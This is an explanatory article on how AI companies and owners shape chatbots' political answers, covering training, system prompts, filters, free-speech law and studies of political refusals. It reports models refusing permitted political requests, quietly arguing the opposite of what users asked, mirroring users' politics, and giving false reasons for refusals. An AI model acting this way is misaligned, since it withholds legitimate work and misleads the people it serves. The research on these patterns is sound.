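# Company speech rules and owners' politics in AI chatbots and image generators

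## What the dispute is about and how a company shapes what a chatbot says

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok produces its answers with a language model, which a company has trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The company also decides how the chatbot treats politics, including which requests it declines, when it sets out both sides of an argument, and which news outlets it draws on. Several of these companies also own a social media platform, or share an owner with one, and those platforms have their own rules about what people may post. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, Google runs YouTube, and Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the developer of Grok. People disagree about whether the politics of such companies and owners influence their AI products, and about whether they should.

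Many people now ask these products political questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), cites polls that put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at 8% to 40%, depending on the wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles County who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and turned to Claude.

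*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Grok and Claude, on 107 proposals shortly before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers used 77 kinds of writing task, such as a short opinion piece, and had another model grade every text from −2 (argues only against the proposal) to +2 (argues only for it). The models differed most on whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants. Grok averaged +1.216 on this proposal, while the other five models averaged −0.034, close to the middle. Of Grok's 77 texts, 43 argued only in favour and five argued against. The grades are provisional because the researchers had not finished checking them against human coders, but further checking is unlikely to eliminate a gap of more than a full point.

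So the person who asked Grok probably gets a case for the reporting duty, and the person who asked Claude probably gets something nearer the middle. Neither asked for a particular position, but someone at the companies chose one for them or let one emerge without choosing it. The dispute is about who that was and what gave them the right.

### Hosting other people's words and generating one's own

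When a Facebook user writes that nurses ought to report migrants, the opinion is the user's. Meta decides whether to carry the post, how prominently to show it and whether to take it down. Platforms have long cited this distinction in response to complaints about politics, and US law supports them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content someone else provided. If one person defames another on Facebook, that person is responsible rather than Meta, as Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) explains. The law also protects a platform's decisions to remove or edit users' posts, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, but it does not protect the platform for content it materially helps to generate.

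No user posted the essay on the reporting duty, so Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what others post, may not cover it. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that when someone challenges ChatGPT's output as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense". The law professor Jess Miers, whom Reason also quotes, calls chatbots "tightly controlled, expressive systems" whose output carries the developer's own editorial framing. But Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that judges would keep extending the protection as far as they could. A Senate bill to exclude AI from it failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected. In May 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster still considered it unsettled whose speech a model's output is.

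These arguments concern liability for libel and other unlawful content, whereas a slanted essay about migration is lawful opinion. They matter here because the platforms' defence was moral as well as legal. Platforms could say they had no politics to answer for because they had not written the words. That defence is much weaker for a company whose own product writes the words.

Users share responsibility with the company for what a chatbot writes. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might see the model and the person prompting it as co-creators. In the Swedish test, when the request called a proposal a good idea, the models argued for it between 83% and 93% of the time. When the request called it a bad idea, they argued against it at least 97% of the time. A one-sided essay that the user asked for is largely the user's own. The company is most responsible for the default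 text, which the chatbot writes when the user has not picked a side.

On X, users can summon Grok into a public argument, and its reply appears among the human posts. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 such threads from March to October 2025 for *@GROKSET* and found that people often called on Grok as an arbiter in disputes over elections, wars and vaccines. Musk's companies thus host the argument and also supply a chatbot that purports to settle it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* advises platforms that add generative AI to keep hosting and generating separate, because Section 230 may protect neutral delivery of users' content but not new output made from it.

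### Five points at which a company's values can enter

A company first shapes a chatbot by choosing the text the model learns from. Millions of strangers wrote that text, but the company's researchers decide what to collect and what to throw out. Reddit, a forum with left-leaning users, and Wikipedia supply a plurality of it, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. If the collected text contains more objections to a reporting duty than arguments for one, the model is more likely to produce objections when a user raises the subject, even if nobody at the company thought about migration. Outsiders see little of the mix of text, and changing it is slow because a new mix takes effect only when the company trains a new model.

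This kind of training produces a system that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the company trains it further, a process called fine-tuning. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the usual procedure. Developers first show the model examples of requests with good responses, and a thousand examples can be enough. The model then produces between four and nine answers to each of many thousands of prompts. Human raters use a codebook to rank the answers from best to worst, and developers train the model again to favour the kinds of answers the raters preferred. For the reporting duty, the codebook would have to specify, directly or by analogy, whether an essay in favour, an essay against, a survey of both or a polite refusal should rank highest.

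Part of this is public, since OpenAI publishes a long statement of intended behaviour, the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of employees have contributed text, that any employee may propose changes, and that a group from several departments approves them. The company usually aims to keep the document no more than three months ahead of what its models do, and it concedes that training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the document. Outsiders can read what the company intends, but they can't see the rankings that were supposed to put it into practice.

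A system prompt works much faster. It is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's message, and changing it alters the model's behaviour without retraining, as the programmer Lucas Hansen explained to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. In July 2025 xAI used one to tell Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased. That instruction would lead the model to discount newspaper commentary on the reporting duty. If the prompt asked for both sides of any contested policy, the model would survey the arguments instead of writing the opinion piece. Companies often make such edits as hurried fixes after an embarrassment, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026).

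Some companies publish their system prompts. Most do not, and many instruct the model to conceal them, though outsiders have extracted several, as *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes. Companies cite trade secrets and the risk that attackers will exploit the wording. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) also lists a more political argument for secrecy, that critics could use a published statement of values to accuse the system of bias.

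Instructing a model to be even-handed does not guarantee that it will be, either. Anthropic adds a public instruction on even-handedness to conversations on its website, claude.ai, but not to requests through its API, the interface that software developers use. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 with and without that instruction on matched requests from opposed political sides. With the instruction, the model's tone became more consistent between the two sides (rising from 39.3% to 50.8%), but its helpfulness became less consistent (falling from 64.3% to 52.4%), so the average hardly changed. Two users could therefore get different treatment from the same model if one used the website and the other used another company's writing tool built on the API.

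Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the company, or a supplier it hires, decides which sites to favour. Truth Search, the chatbot of the platform Truth Social, runs on a search product from another company, Perplexity. Brookings found that Truth Social seemed to have changed little except the sources. The chatbot cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every query, but its answers still came out left of centre on two political quizzes. Similarly, a chatbot could cite only opponents of immigration and still argue against the reporting duty. A new list of favoured outlets can take effect at once. This choice is easier to inspect than most because users can see the links beneath an answer, but they cannot see which outlets were left out.

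Finally, companies use filters, separate programs that block a request before it reaches the model or alter the answer on its way out. The company decides what triggers them, and a new one works as soon as engineers install it. A filter on election topics might answer the question about migrants with a stock refusal, and the user could not tell whether the refusal came from the filter or from a habit learned in fine-tuning. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot declined 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. The cause of that difference could lie at several of these points.

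Outsiders face this difficulty with almost any political answer. When Grok moved to the right in July 2025, Hansen attributed the shift to the new system prompt, while Brookings thought fine-tuning was the more likely cause. The cause of the Swedish result is slightly easier to infer. Bruinsma and colleagues sent each request separately through an API service, so the Grok app's system prompt was probably absent, and Grok's support for the reporting duty more likely came from training. The researchers do not draw this conclusion themselves. They list training data, fine-tuning, system instructions and safety policies as possible causes of such patterns, and warn against reading an ideology into these patterns.

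The comparison is also complicated because one chatbot may give different users different answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 American ChatGPT users ask identical election questions in their own accounts, with the product's memory of past conversations on and off. Turning memory on moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, and only 2 of 576 answers gave outright voting advice. Timoneda found bigger differences with scripted users who revealed their politics in small talk and then asked about abortion. OpenAI's model mirrored every user's politics, while Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with others.

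### Where a slant can come from

Accusations of bias tend to conflate four possible causes that require different evidence: accident, a company's declared values, commercial caution and an owner's personal politics.

Chatbots and image generators probably often acquire a political slant by accident. Gab, a right-wing platform, says that it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Yet in a Washington Post test that The Decoder reported, Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, which Gab is unlikely to have wanted. Google's Gemini model generated historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, apparently because Google accidentally overcorrected for racial bias. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models by eight companies. On 18 of 30 political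 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. A common cause, such as similar training data, explains this shared slant better than eight separate decisions to favour the left, though similar staff making similar judgments could also produce it.

A company may instead declare its values, as Gab did. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. Critics can compare such a declaration with how the product behaves and complain when the two differ.

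Commercial caution can produce the same text as a belief in objectivity. A company that fears losing customers or officials' goodwill has reason to prefer bland answers, whatever its staff believe. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, a co-author of the Swedish study, says most of the companies seem to strive for "fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among its goals. A balanced essay on the reporting duty might therefore come from either motive, and the company itself might be unable to say which.

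An owner's politics can conflict with both the company's declared values and its commercial interest. Johansson says that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views, and that more of those values appear in Grok's Swedish texts. Her remark goes further than the paper she co-wrote. An owner may also fail to get the chatbot he wants. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who rated the major models available by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing of them. Showing an owner's influence requires evidence that somebody changed the product to suit the owner. Quiroz-Gutierrez, reporting on the July 2025 instructions, wrote that it was unclear whether Musk was behind them.

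### Whether products inherit politics and whether they should

Tests and company records could in principle show whether chatbots take on the politics of their makers and owners, but they can't settle whether chatbots should. Someone may be convinced that Grok reflects Musk's opinions and see nothing wrong with that, just as a newspaper may reflect its owner's. Someone else may doubt that any owner has shaped any chatbot and still object to the power involved, since, as Timoneda argues, whoever controls such a system can change its political speech without notice and without any outside check on the content. Some facts would still matter a good deal to the moral argument, such as how many votes slanted answers change.

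People who argue about what companies should do mostly hold one of four positions. Some say a company may give its chatbot whatever politics it likes, as a publisher may. Others want every chatbot to favour no side. A third group wants users, the public or an independent body to choose the standard instead of the company. A fourth wants government to require neutrality, as President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" does for the models that federal agencies buy.

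## How rules for social media posts became rules for chatbot answers

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, social media companies had spent about a decade writing rules against lawful speech they did not want to host. In 2011, the hate-speech policies of eight large platforms protected an average of fewer than five characteristics, such as race or religion. By 2020 the average was 12. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, take these counts from earlier work at The Future of Free Speech, the think tank where both work. They suggest, though this is a guess about motives, that AI companies wrote strict rules from the start because they had watched the public blame platforms for the 2016 US election, the Rohingya genocide and the attack on the US Capitol.

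### The same categories and the same kinds of filter

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago compared the content policies of AI tools with those of social media platforms. In late 2024 they collected the policies of 14 tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's chatbot and the image generator Midjourney, and sorted them with a scheme that other researchers had built for 43 platforms that host users' posts. All but one of the tools banned four kinds of content: material that harms people or groups, violations of privacy or copyright, misinformation and other deception, and sexual or violent material. Most large platforms also ban the first three, and the researchers concluded that the AI companies had modelled their policies on the platforms'. The AI companies were often stricter about sex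 and violence, which many platforms let each user filter.

Five of the 14 tools came from companies with several products, and four of those companies had general terms of service that also covered content in the AI tool.

Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, also set rules for uploads, as a social media platform does, before it set rules for how people used the models. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the site began with almost no moderation and published a fuller content policy in mid-2023, after criticism. It used Rekognition, an Amazon image-recognition service, to flag mature images, and promised that a human moderator would check new images from models of real people. In November 2023 Civitai changed its terms to cover use of the models as well.

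Seven of the 14 tools' policies mention automated detection and five mention human reviewers, but they give few details. Adobe's guidelines for its image generator Firefly refer only to "available technologies, vendors, or processes", so a user can't tell whether Adobe's staff or a contractor checks the images. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2025), Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues point out that generative AI now relies on the kind of filter that platforms have long applied to posts. Those filters have a history of wrongly flagging content by and about marginalised groups, and the AI companies' filters may have inherited this error.

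Rules about election content carried over too. Gao and colleagues report that ChatGPT declined more than 250,000 requests for images of political campaigns before the 2024 US election, as a precaution against misinformation.

A rule that makes sense for a public post may make less sense for a private answer. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama base this argument on the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on when speech amounts to criminal incitement. It lists six factors: the context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content, how widely the speech spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. A chatbot's answer goes to one person who asked for it, so its spread is small and harm is less likely. They conclude that most limits on hate speech should apply where people publish. Yet they found that the AI companies' hate-speech rules were broader and vaguer than the platforms'. Their argument is strong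 when a user wants to know why people hold a view. It is weaker when the user asks for a finished Facebook post, because that user probably means to publish it and could ask for a hundred more.

### Notice, appeal and public reporting

Companies carried over the prohibitions from social media more fully than the protections for users. Gao and colleagues found that companies clearly described a way to appeal, short of legal action, for only five of the 14 tools, and most of those appeals concerned suspended accounts rather than blocked requests. Only five tools had instructions for reporting bad output other than copyright violations. The image generator DreamStudio advised users who disliked a blurred result to try a different prompt.

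The researchers also studied complaints on Reddit. According to the University of Chicago's summary, identical requests could have different outcomes, explanations were generic, and appeals could be very slow. Fiction writers ran into blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. People who post complaints are not typical users, so the complaints show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

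The earlier study of 43 platforms found that most kinds of moderation decision came with no appeal. Platforms and AI companies differ more in how open they are about government pressure. Meta, Google and X publish information about governments' demands to remove posts. Since 2024 Meta has also told users when it removes a post at a government's request, according to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the body of outside experts that makes binding decisions on what Meta's platforms should allow. The Board could not establish how AI companies handle such demands. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight AI companies and also found little disclosure of government requests, with Google doing best.

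When a government outlaws a post, platforms such as Meta can also hide it only in that country. But a model that has learned to avoid a subject will probably avoid it for users in every country.

The policies of 12 of the 14 tools also make the user ultimately liable for what the tool produces. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that many social media platforms treat AI-generated posts as ordinary user posts and hold the user accountable for them. If a chatbot writes a misleading post about a ballot measure and someone publishes it, both the chatbot company and the platform can say the user is responsible, even though the chatbot generated the text.

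### Refusals from 2024 to 2025

The Future of Free Speech has run several tests of how the rules work in practice. In January 2024 Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama sent the same 28 requests to each chatbot. Ten asked for the arguments behind a contested view, for example that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. The other 18 asked for a Facebook post promoting such a view. They had reviewed six companies' policies but scored only five chatbots, because Cohere's often argued incoherently or for the wrong side.

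The five chatbots refused 41% of the requests on average, and the vast majority of the refusals were of requests for Facebook posts. Claude 2 supplied arguments all ten times it was asked but wrote none of the 18 posts requested. The chatbots would also often write for one side of an issue but not the other, which is a more serious complaint against them than general caution.

In April 2025 the think tank reported that some models had become more open. That August and September, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test, sending 64 requests to each of eight models. The topics included the war in Ukraine, the status of Taiwan, reparations for racism, and the court ruling that barred Marine Le Pen from running for president of France.

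| Company | Requests fulfilled, January 2024 | Requests fulfilled, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | not tested | 100% (Grok 4) |
| Meta | not tested | 95% (Llama 4) |
| Mistral AI | not tested | 95% (Mistral Medium 3.1) |
| Google | 46% (Gemini) | 91% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| OpenAI | 71% (GPT-3.5) | 80% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 80% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude 2) | 73% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
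| Alibaba | not tested | 53% (Qwen3) |
| AI21 Labs | 93% (Jurassic-2) | not tested |
| Inflection | 46% (Pi) | not tested |

In 2025, the models refused an average of about 17% of requests. The comparison with 2024 is rough because the researchers changed the requests and most of the companies, and sent each request only once. They also used the API instead of the public websites, though a small check found no difference. Still, Google's and Anthropic's refusal rates roughly doubled, and the new requests are unlikely to explain all of the increase. Only the two Chinese companies' models refused to supply arguments, and only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

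The same report ranks the models by "free-speech culture". Grok 4 came first with 65.2%, followed by GPT-5 (60.3%), Claude Sonnet 4 (58.6%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.4%) and Llama 4 (57.9%). Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba came last. The score combines the test with 27 questions on matters such as company policy and disclosure. Grok led because of the terms and policies category, where it earned 11 of 16 points and no rival earned more than seven. xAI was the only company with no rules on hate speech or disinformation. Without the terms and policies category, Grok would have come fourth, behind GPT-5, Llama 4 and Gemini, partly because xAI earned no points for openness about training.

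In a separate chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University found that none of the four models they tested refused any request, which seems at first to contradict these refusal rates. They took 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States, from the New York Times to Infowars, and used software to turn them into 264 yes-or-no questions of opinion. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each question both ways and to write a social media post for each side. Each model produced 1,056 texts.

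Some models argued the opposite of what was requested. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each argued "yes" 22% of the time when asked for a post arguing "no". When asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek 13%. Gemini's rates were 2% to 3%, and Grok's 2% to 6%. GPT-4o graded all the texts, and in a check its grades matched those of human coders 89% of the time. Grading errors probably don't explain most of the 22%, since the same grading found so few reversals by Gemini.

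Some of the reversals look political. GPT-4o reversed three of five posts that were meant to oppose funding for public broadcasting, and DeepSeek defended China when it was meant to accuse China of destabilising the Middle East. Others look more like common sense. The software required arguments on both sides of every question, so DeepSeek was meant to argue that event organisers need not always put safety first, but it argued that they must.

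The two chapters' results differ partly because the researchers counted refusals differently. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues treated an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, while Greene and Shapiro counted it separately, as "soft moderation". Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also chose controversial topics on purpose, while Greene and Shapiro used headlines, many of which are tame. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which summarises the whole report, concludes that outright refusal has become rare and that there is "modest evidence" of soft moderation. That conclusion fits the headline results better than those for Alibaba's model, which failed to fulfil 47% of the requests on controversial topics.

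Counting refusals may overstate how much companies have loosened their rules, because a model can appear to comply without doing what the user asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes such answers from newer models such as GPT-5. It also found a marked increase in GPT-5's refusals on content-policy grounds, even though most of the test material came from Wikipedia. In one refusal, the model would not repeat a passage because of "derogatory stereotypes about protected groups", a phrase that could have come from a platform's hate-speech policy.

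### Whether a chatbot changes when its sister platform does

If platform rules still shaped chatbot rules, a company that loosened its rules for posts should soon loosen its rules for chatbot answers. Meta, X and Google all changed their platform rules in these years, with different results.

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and lift restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. In April, Meta released Llama 4 and said in the announcement that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. It also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on such topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The same change of outlook at Meta could explain both decisions, but the public evidence connects them only by date, and the 7% refusal rate was already low. Meta's written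 rules for AI also did not follow the platform's, since they still banned misinformation, without defining it, when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected them in May and June 2025.

Political pressure on Meta's chatbot is better documented in the case of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He sued Meta for defamation in April 2025 because Meta AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the Capitol. They settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing political bias in its AI. His role resulted from the lawsuit, not from Meta's rules for Facebook posts. The settlement shows that an outsider with declared politics gained access to the company, but not that any of the chatbot's answers changed as a result.

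X and Grok resemble each other more closely. After Musk bought Twitter (later renamed X) in October 2022, he restored many suspended accounts and stopped enforcing its policy on Covid misinformation. xAI introduced Grok a year later, and its promoters presented it as "anti-woke". Grok's rules and its behaviour in the 2025 test were the loosest of the eight, and it has also allowed sexualised images of real people. The most likely explanation is that Musk controls both companies and wanted both products to be less restrictive. That would explain the resemblance even if xAI copied nothing from X's rules.

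In June 2023 YouTube, which Google owns, stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. That December Google announced that it would limit which election questions its chatbot, then called Bard, and its AI search would answer before the 2024 election. The decisions went in opposite directions but are compatible, since Google may be willing to host a user's claim about voting machines and still not want its own product to write one.

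Companies without a social media platform also became more permissive. Anthropic's models loosened about as much as Google's, and Mistral's model was as permissive as Meta's. Industry-wide pressures, such as complaints of political bias and users' irritation with refusals, explain this better than changes on Facebook or X.

### Refusals to criticise foreign governments

Governments can also influence what chatbots refuse. In *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) warns that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so one government's demands may affect users elsewhere.

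The Oversight Board looked for this effect in March 2026. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that separate trustees manage. The Board says that it tested Meta's model in the same way as the others and that Meta had no role in the study.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

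Each model received seven requests about every target. Two asked for a protest flyer and a satirical poem criticising the target. Three asked, yes or no, whether the target was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two asked for theoretical justifications of violence against the target and for a violent satirical poem. The researchers made each request five times, for a total of 14,000, and received 13,524 usable responses. Software classified each response as refusal or compliance, counting answers that dodged the task as refusals. In a separate check, its classifications matched human judgement 97% of the time.

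On average, the models refused to write the flyers and poems 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. The rates varied widely between models, as these eight show.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
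| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Anthropic's two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, were released in May 2025 and were older than some of the competing models, so the figures are a poor guide to how the companies compare today.

The gap did not appear for every kind of request. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused the violent requests 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. The exception on violence was xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which refused 89% of those requests about restrictive places and 61% about permissive ones, though it did not treat the two groups differently when the request was for peaceful criticism.

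When models gave opinions, they were more likely to favour supporting permissive governments and to advise against protest against restrictive ones. The advice against protest may have reflected concern about risk rather than sympathy for the rulers. Of 232 answers stating that there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk in the reasoning, compared with 12% of such answers about permissive governments. But the user appeared to be in Australia, where protesting against the Saudi government, for example, is legal.

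The Board says it can't identify the cause of the gap, but its study design rules out some explanations. The researchers used the API, gave every model the same short system prompt and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so neither those filters nor instructions in the consumer apps can explain the gap. The remaining possible causes are the training text, the fine-tuning and any deliberate restriction built into a model, and each could produce the same refusal. For example, a model trained on many reports of people jailed for insulting the Thai king may link the subject with danger without anyone having planned it.

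The models' own explanations for refusals are unreliable, because a language model can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes writing that it could not make one about "any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Some results don't fit the idea that the models simply reproduce national law. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, even though Turkey prosecutes people who insult its president. Models may be responding to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text, which often, but not always, coincides with harsh laws. A single company-wide rule at Google is also an unlikely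 explanation, since Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests that Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the time. The Board suspects that the weaker patterns come from training data and the more consistent ones from later training. Confirming that would require the companies' internal records, and the Board wants companies to disclose any government request that affects a model's output.

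## The view that a company may give its chatbot its own politics

People who hold this view usually compare chatbot companies to newspapers. A newspaper's owner may make the paper conservative, hire editors who agree and endorse a candidate before every election. Readers who object can complain or buy another paper, but they can't make the owner print the other side. On this view, a chatbot company may likewise choose its chatbot's politics, since it already chooses the text its model learns from and the answers its raters reward.

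### From newspapers to feeds to chatbots

In Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in any newspaper that attacked them, because the law overrode the newspaper's judgement about what to print. Supporters of the law had argued that a few owners controlled too much of the press, an argument people now make about AI companies, but the Court did not think this justified the law.

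Fifty years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to social media in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts for the views they expressed. According to the Free Speech Center's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC (2024)*, Justice Elena Kagan treated Tornillo as the key precedent. She wrote that the First Amendment protects a company that compiles other people's speech from government orders to include messages it would rather leave out, even if it already carries nearly everything. She also wrote that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased", a line that NetChoice, the trade association in the case, quotes on its website.

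Moody is a weaker precedent than that language suggests. The Court did not finally decide whether the laws were valid. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, from the privacy group EPIC, reads the opinion as protecting only platforms that enforce their own content guidelines. A chatbot slant that follows from a written company policy would fit that reading fairly well, but one that nobody at the company intended might not.

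Even if a company expresses itself by ranking strangers' posts, its chatbot's answers raise a further difficulty, because no person wrote them. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, accept that an AI program has no self to express. But they argue that the company behind it is trying to produce reliable answers, much as a publisher founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting, and that it does so by selecting data and fine-tuning instead of hiring reporters. They acknowledge, however, that a company's hiring and budgeting also affect what it says, and that the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of those decisions. Employees also have not written, or even seen, much of what the model produces. They conclude that whether the company has speech rights in such text "may thus be hard" to decide.

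They find a company's claim to be speaking through its model stronger when people carefully craft the model to reflect their own views. On this view, Gab, which set out to build a conservative chatbot, has a better claim than a company whose model leans left unintentionally because of its training data.

Volokh and colleagues put more weight on the rights of users. The Supreme Court has upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, and people may read Aristotle even though the dead have no constitutional rights. A law against AI output that criticised the government would likewise deprive readers of speech they have a right to receive. People also write with these tools, so restricting the tools restricts their own speech. But this argument gives little support to an owner who wants to choose a chatbot's politics, because it protects a neutral chatbot as well as a partisan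 one. Users also can't invoke the First Amendment against xAI, because it restrains only government.

Barthold (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, makes a bolder case for the companies in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that as long as a person made some choice along the way, courts should ask only whether the finished product is expressive. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where all his paint would land, yet nobody thinks his paintings lack protection. Barthold also says that the scandal over Gemini's historical pictures in 2024 made people angry with Google because they understood that Google controlled the model's opinions. The anger shows that people held Google responsible, but it is weaker evidence that the pictures expressed Google's views, since people also hold a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes.

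Other legal scholars reject the comparison between AI systems and editors. Amanda Peters, cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), argues that an AI system may look like an editor without serving the values that lead the law to protect editors. Peter Salib warns in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that protecting AI outputs as speech could have dire consequences for lawmaking as Congress considers safety rules.

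### What has happened in court

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot that played a Game of Thrones character, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, was one of the first judges to consider the companies' argument that chatbot output is speech. In May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it.

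Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He thought the open question was whose speech it was. According to the judge, the companies based their defence on listeners' rights and did not claim a publisher's right of their own. Goldman saw why they might do this, since a company that never claims to be the publisher can still deny being one if someone sues it for defamation. A company that wants a newspaper's freedom to take sides would have to give up that denial.

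Garcia offers little guidance on political slant. Judge Conway put off deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech, and the parties later settled. The case also concerned a child's death, not political speech such as an essay on immigration policy, which American courts protect most strongly.

xAI has since made the claim that the defendants in Garcia avoided. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law that requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It called developing a model an "expressive act" and cited Moody, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports. Before the month was out, Colorado's attorney general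 had agreed not to enforce the law while legislators considered replacing it, which made an early ruling less likely. Litigants were still contesting the point that October. A widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University argued that the First Amendment could not shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT had helped the gunman, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

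### Several chatbots with different politics

Another defence of political chatbots, which does not depend on American law, is that no answer to a political question is neutral. If that is true, a company that claims neutrality is only hiding its standard, and people would be better off with several chatbots that are open about their different politics.

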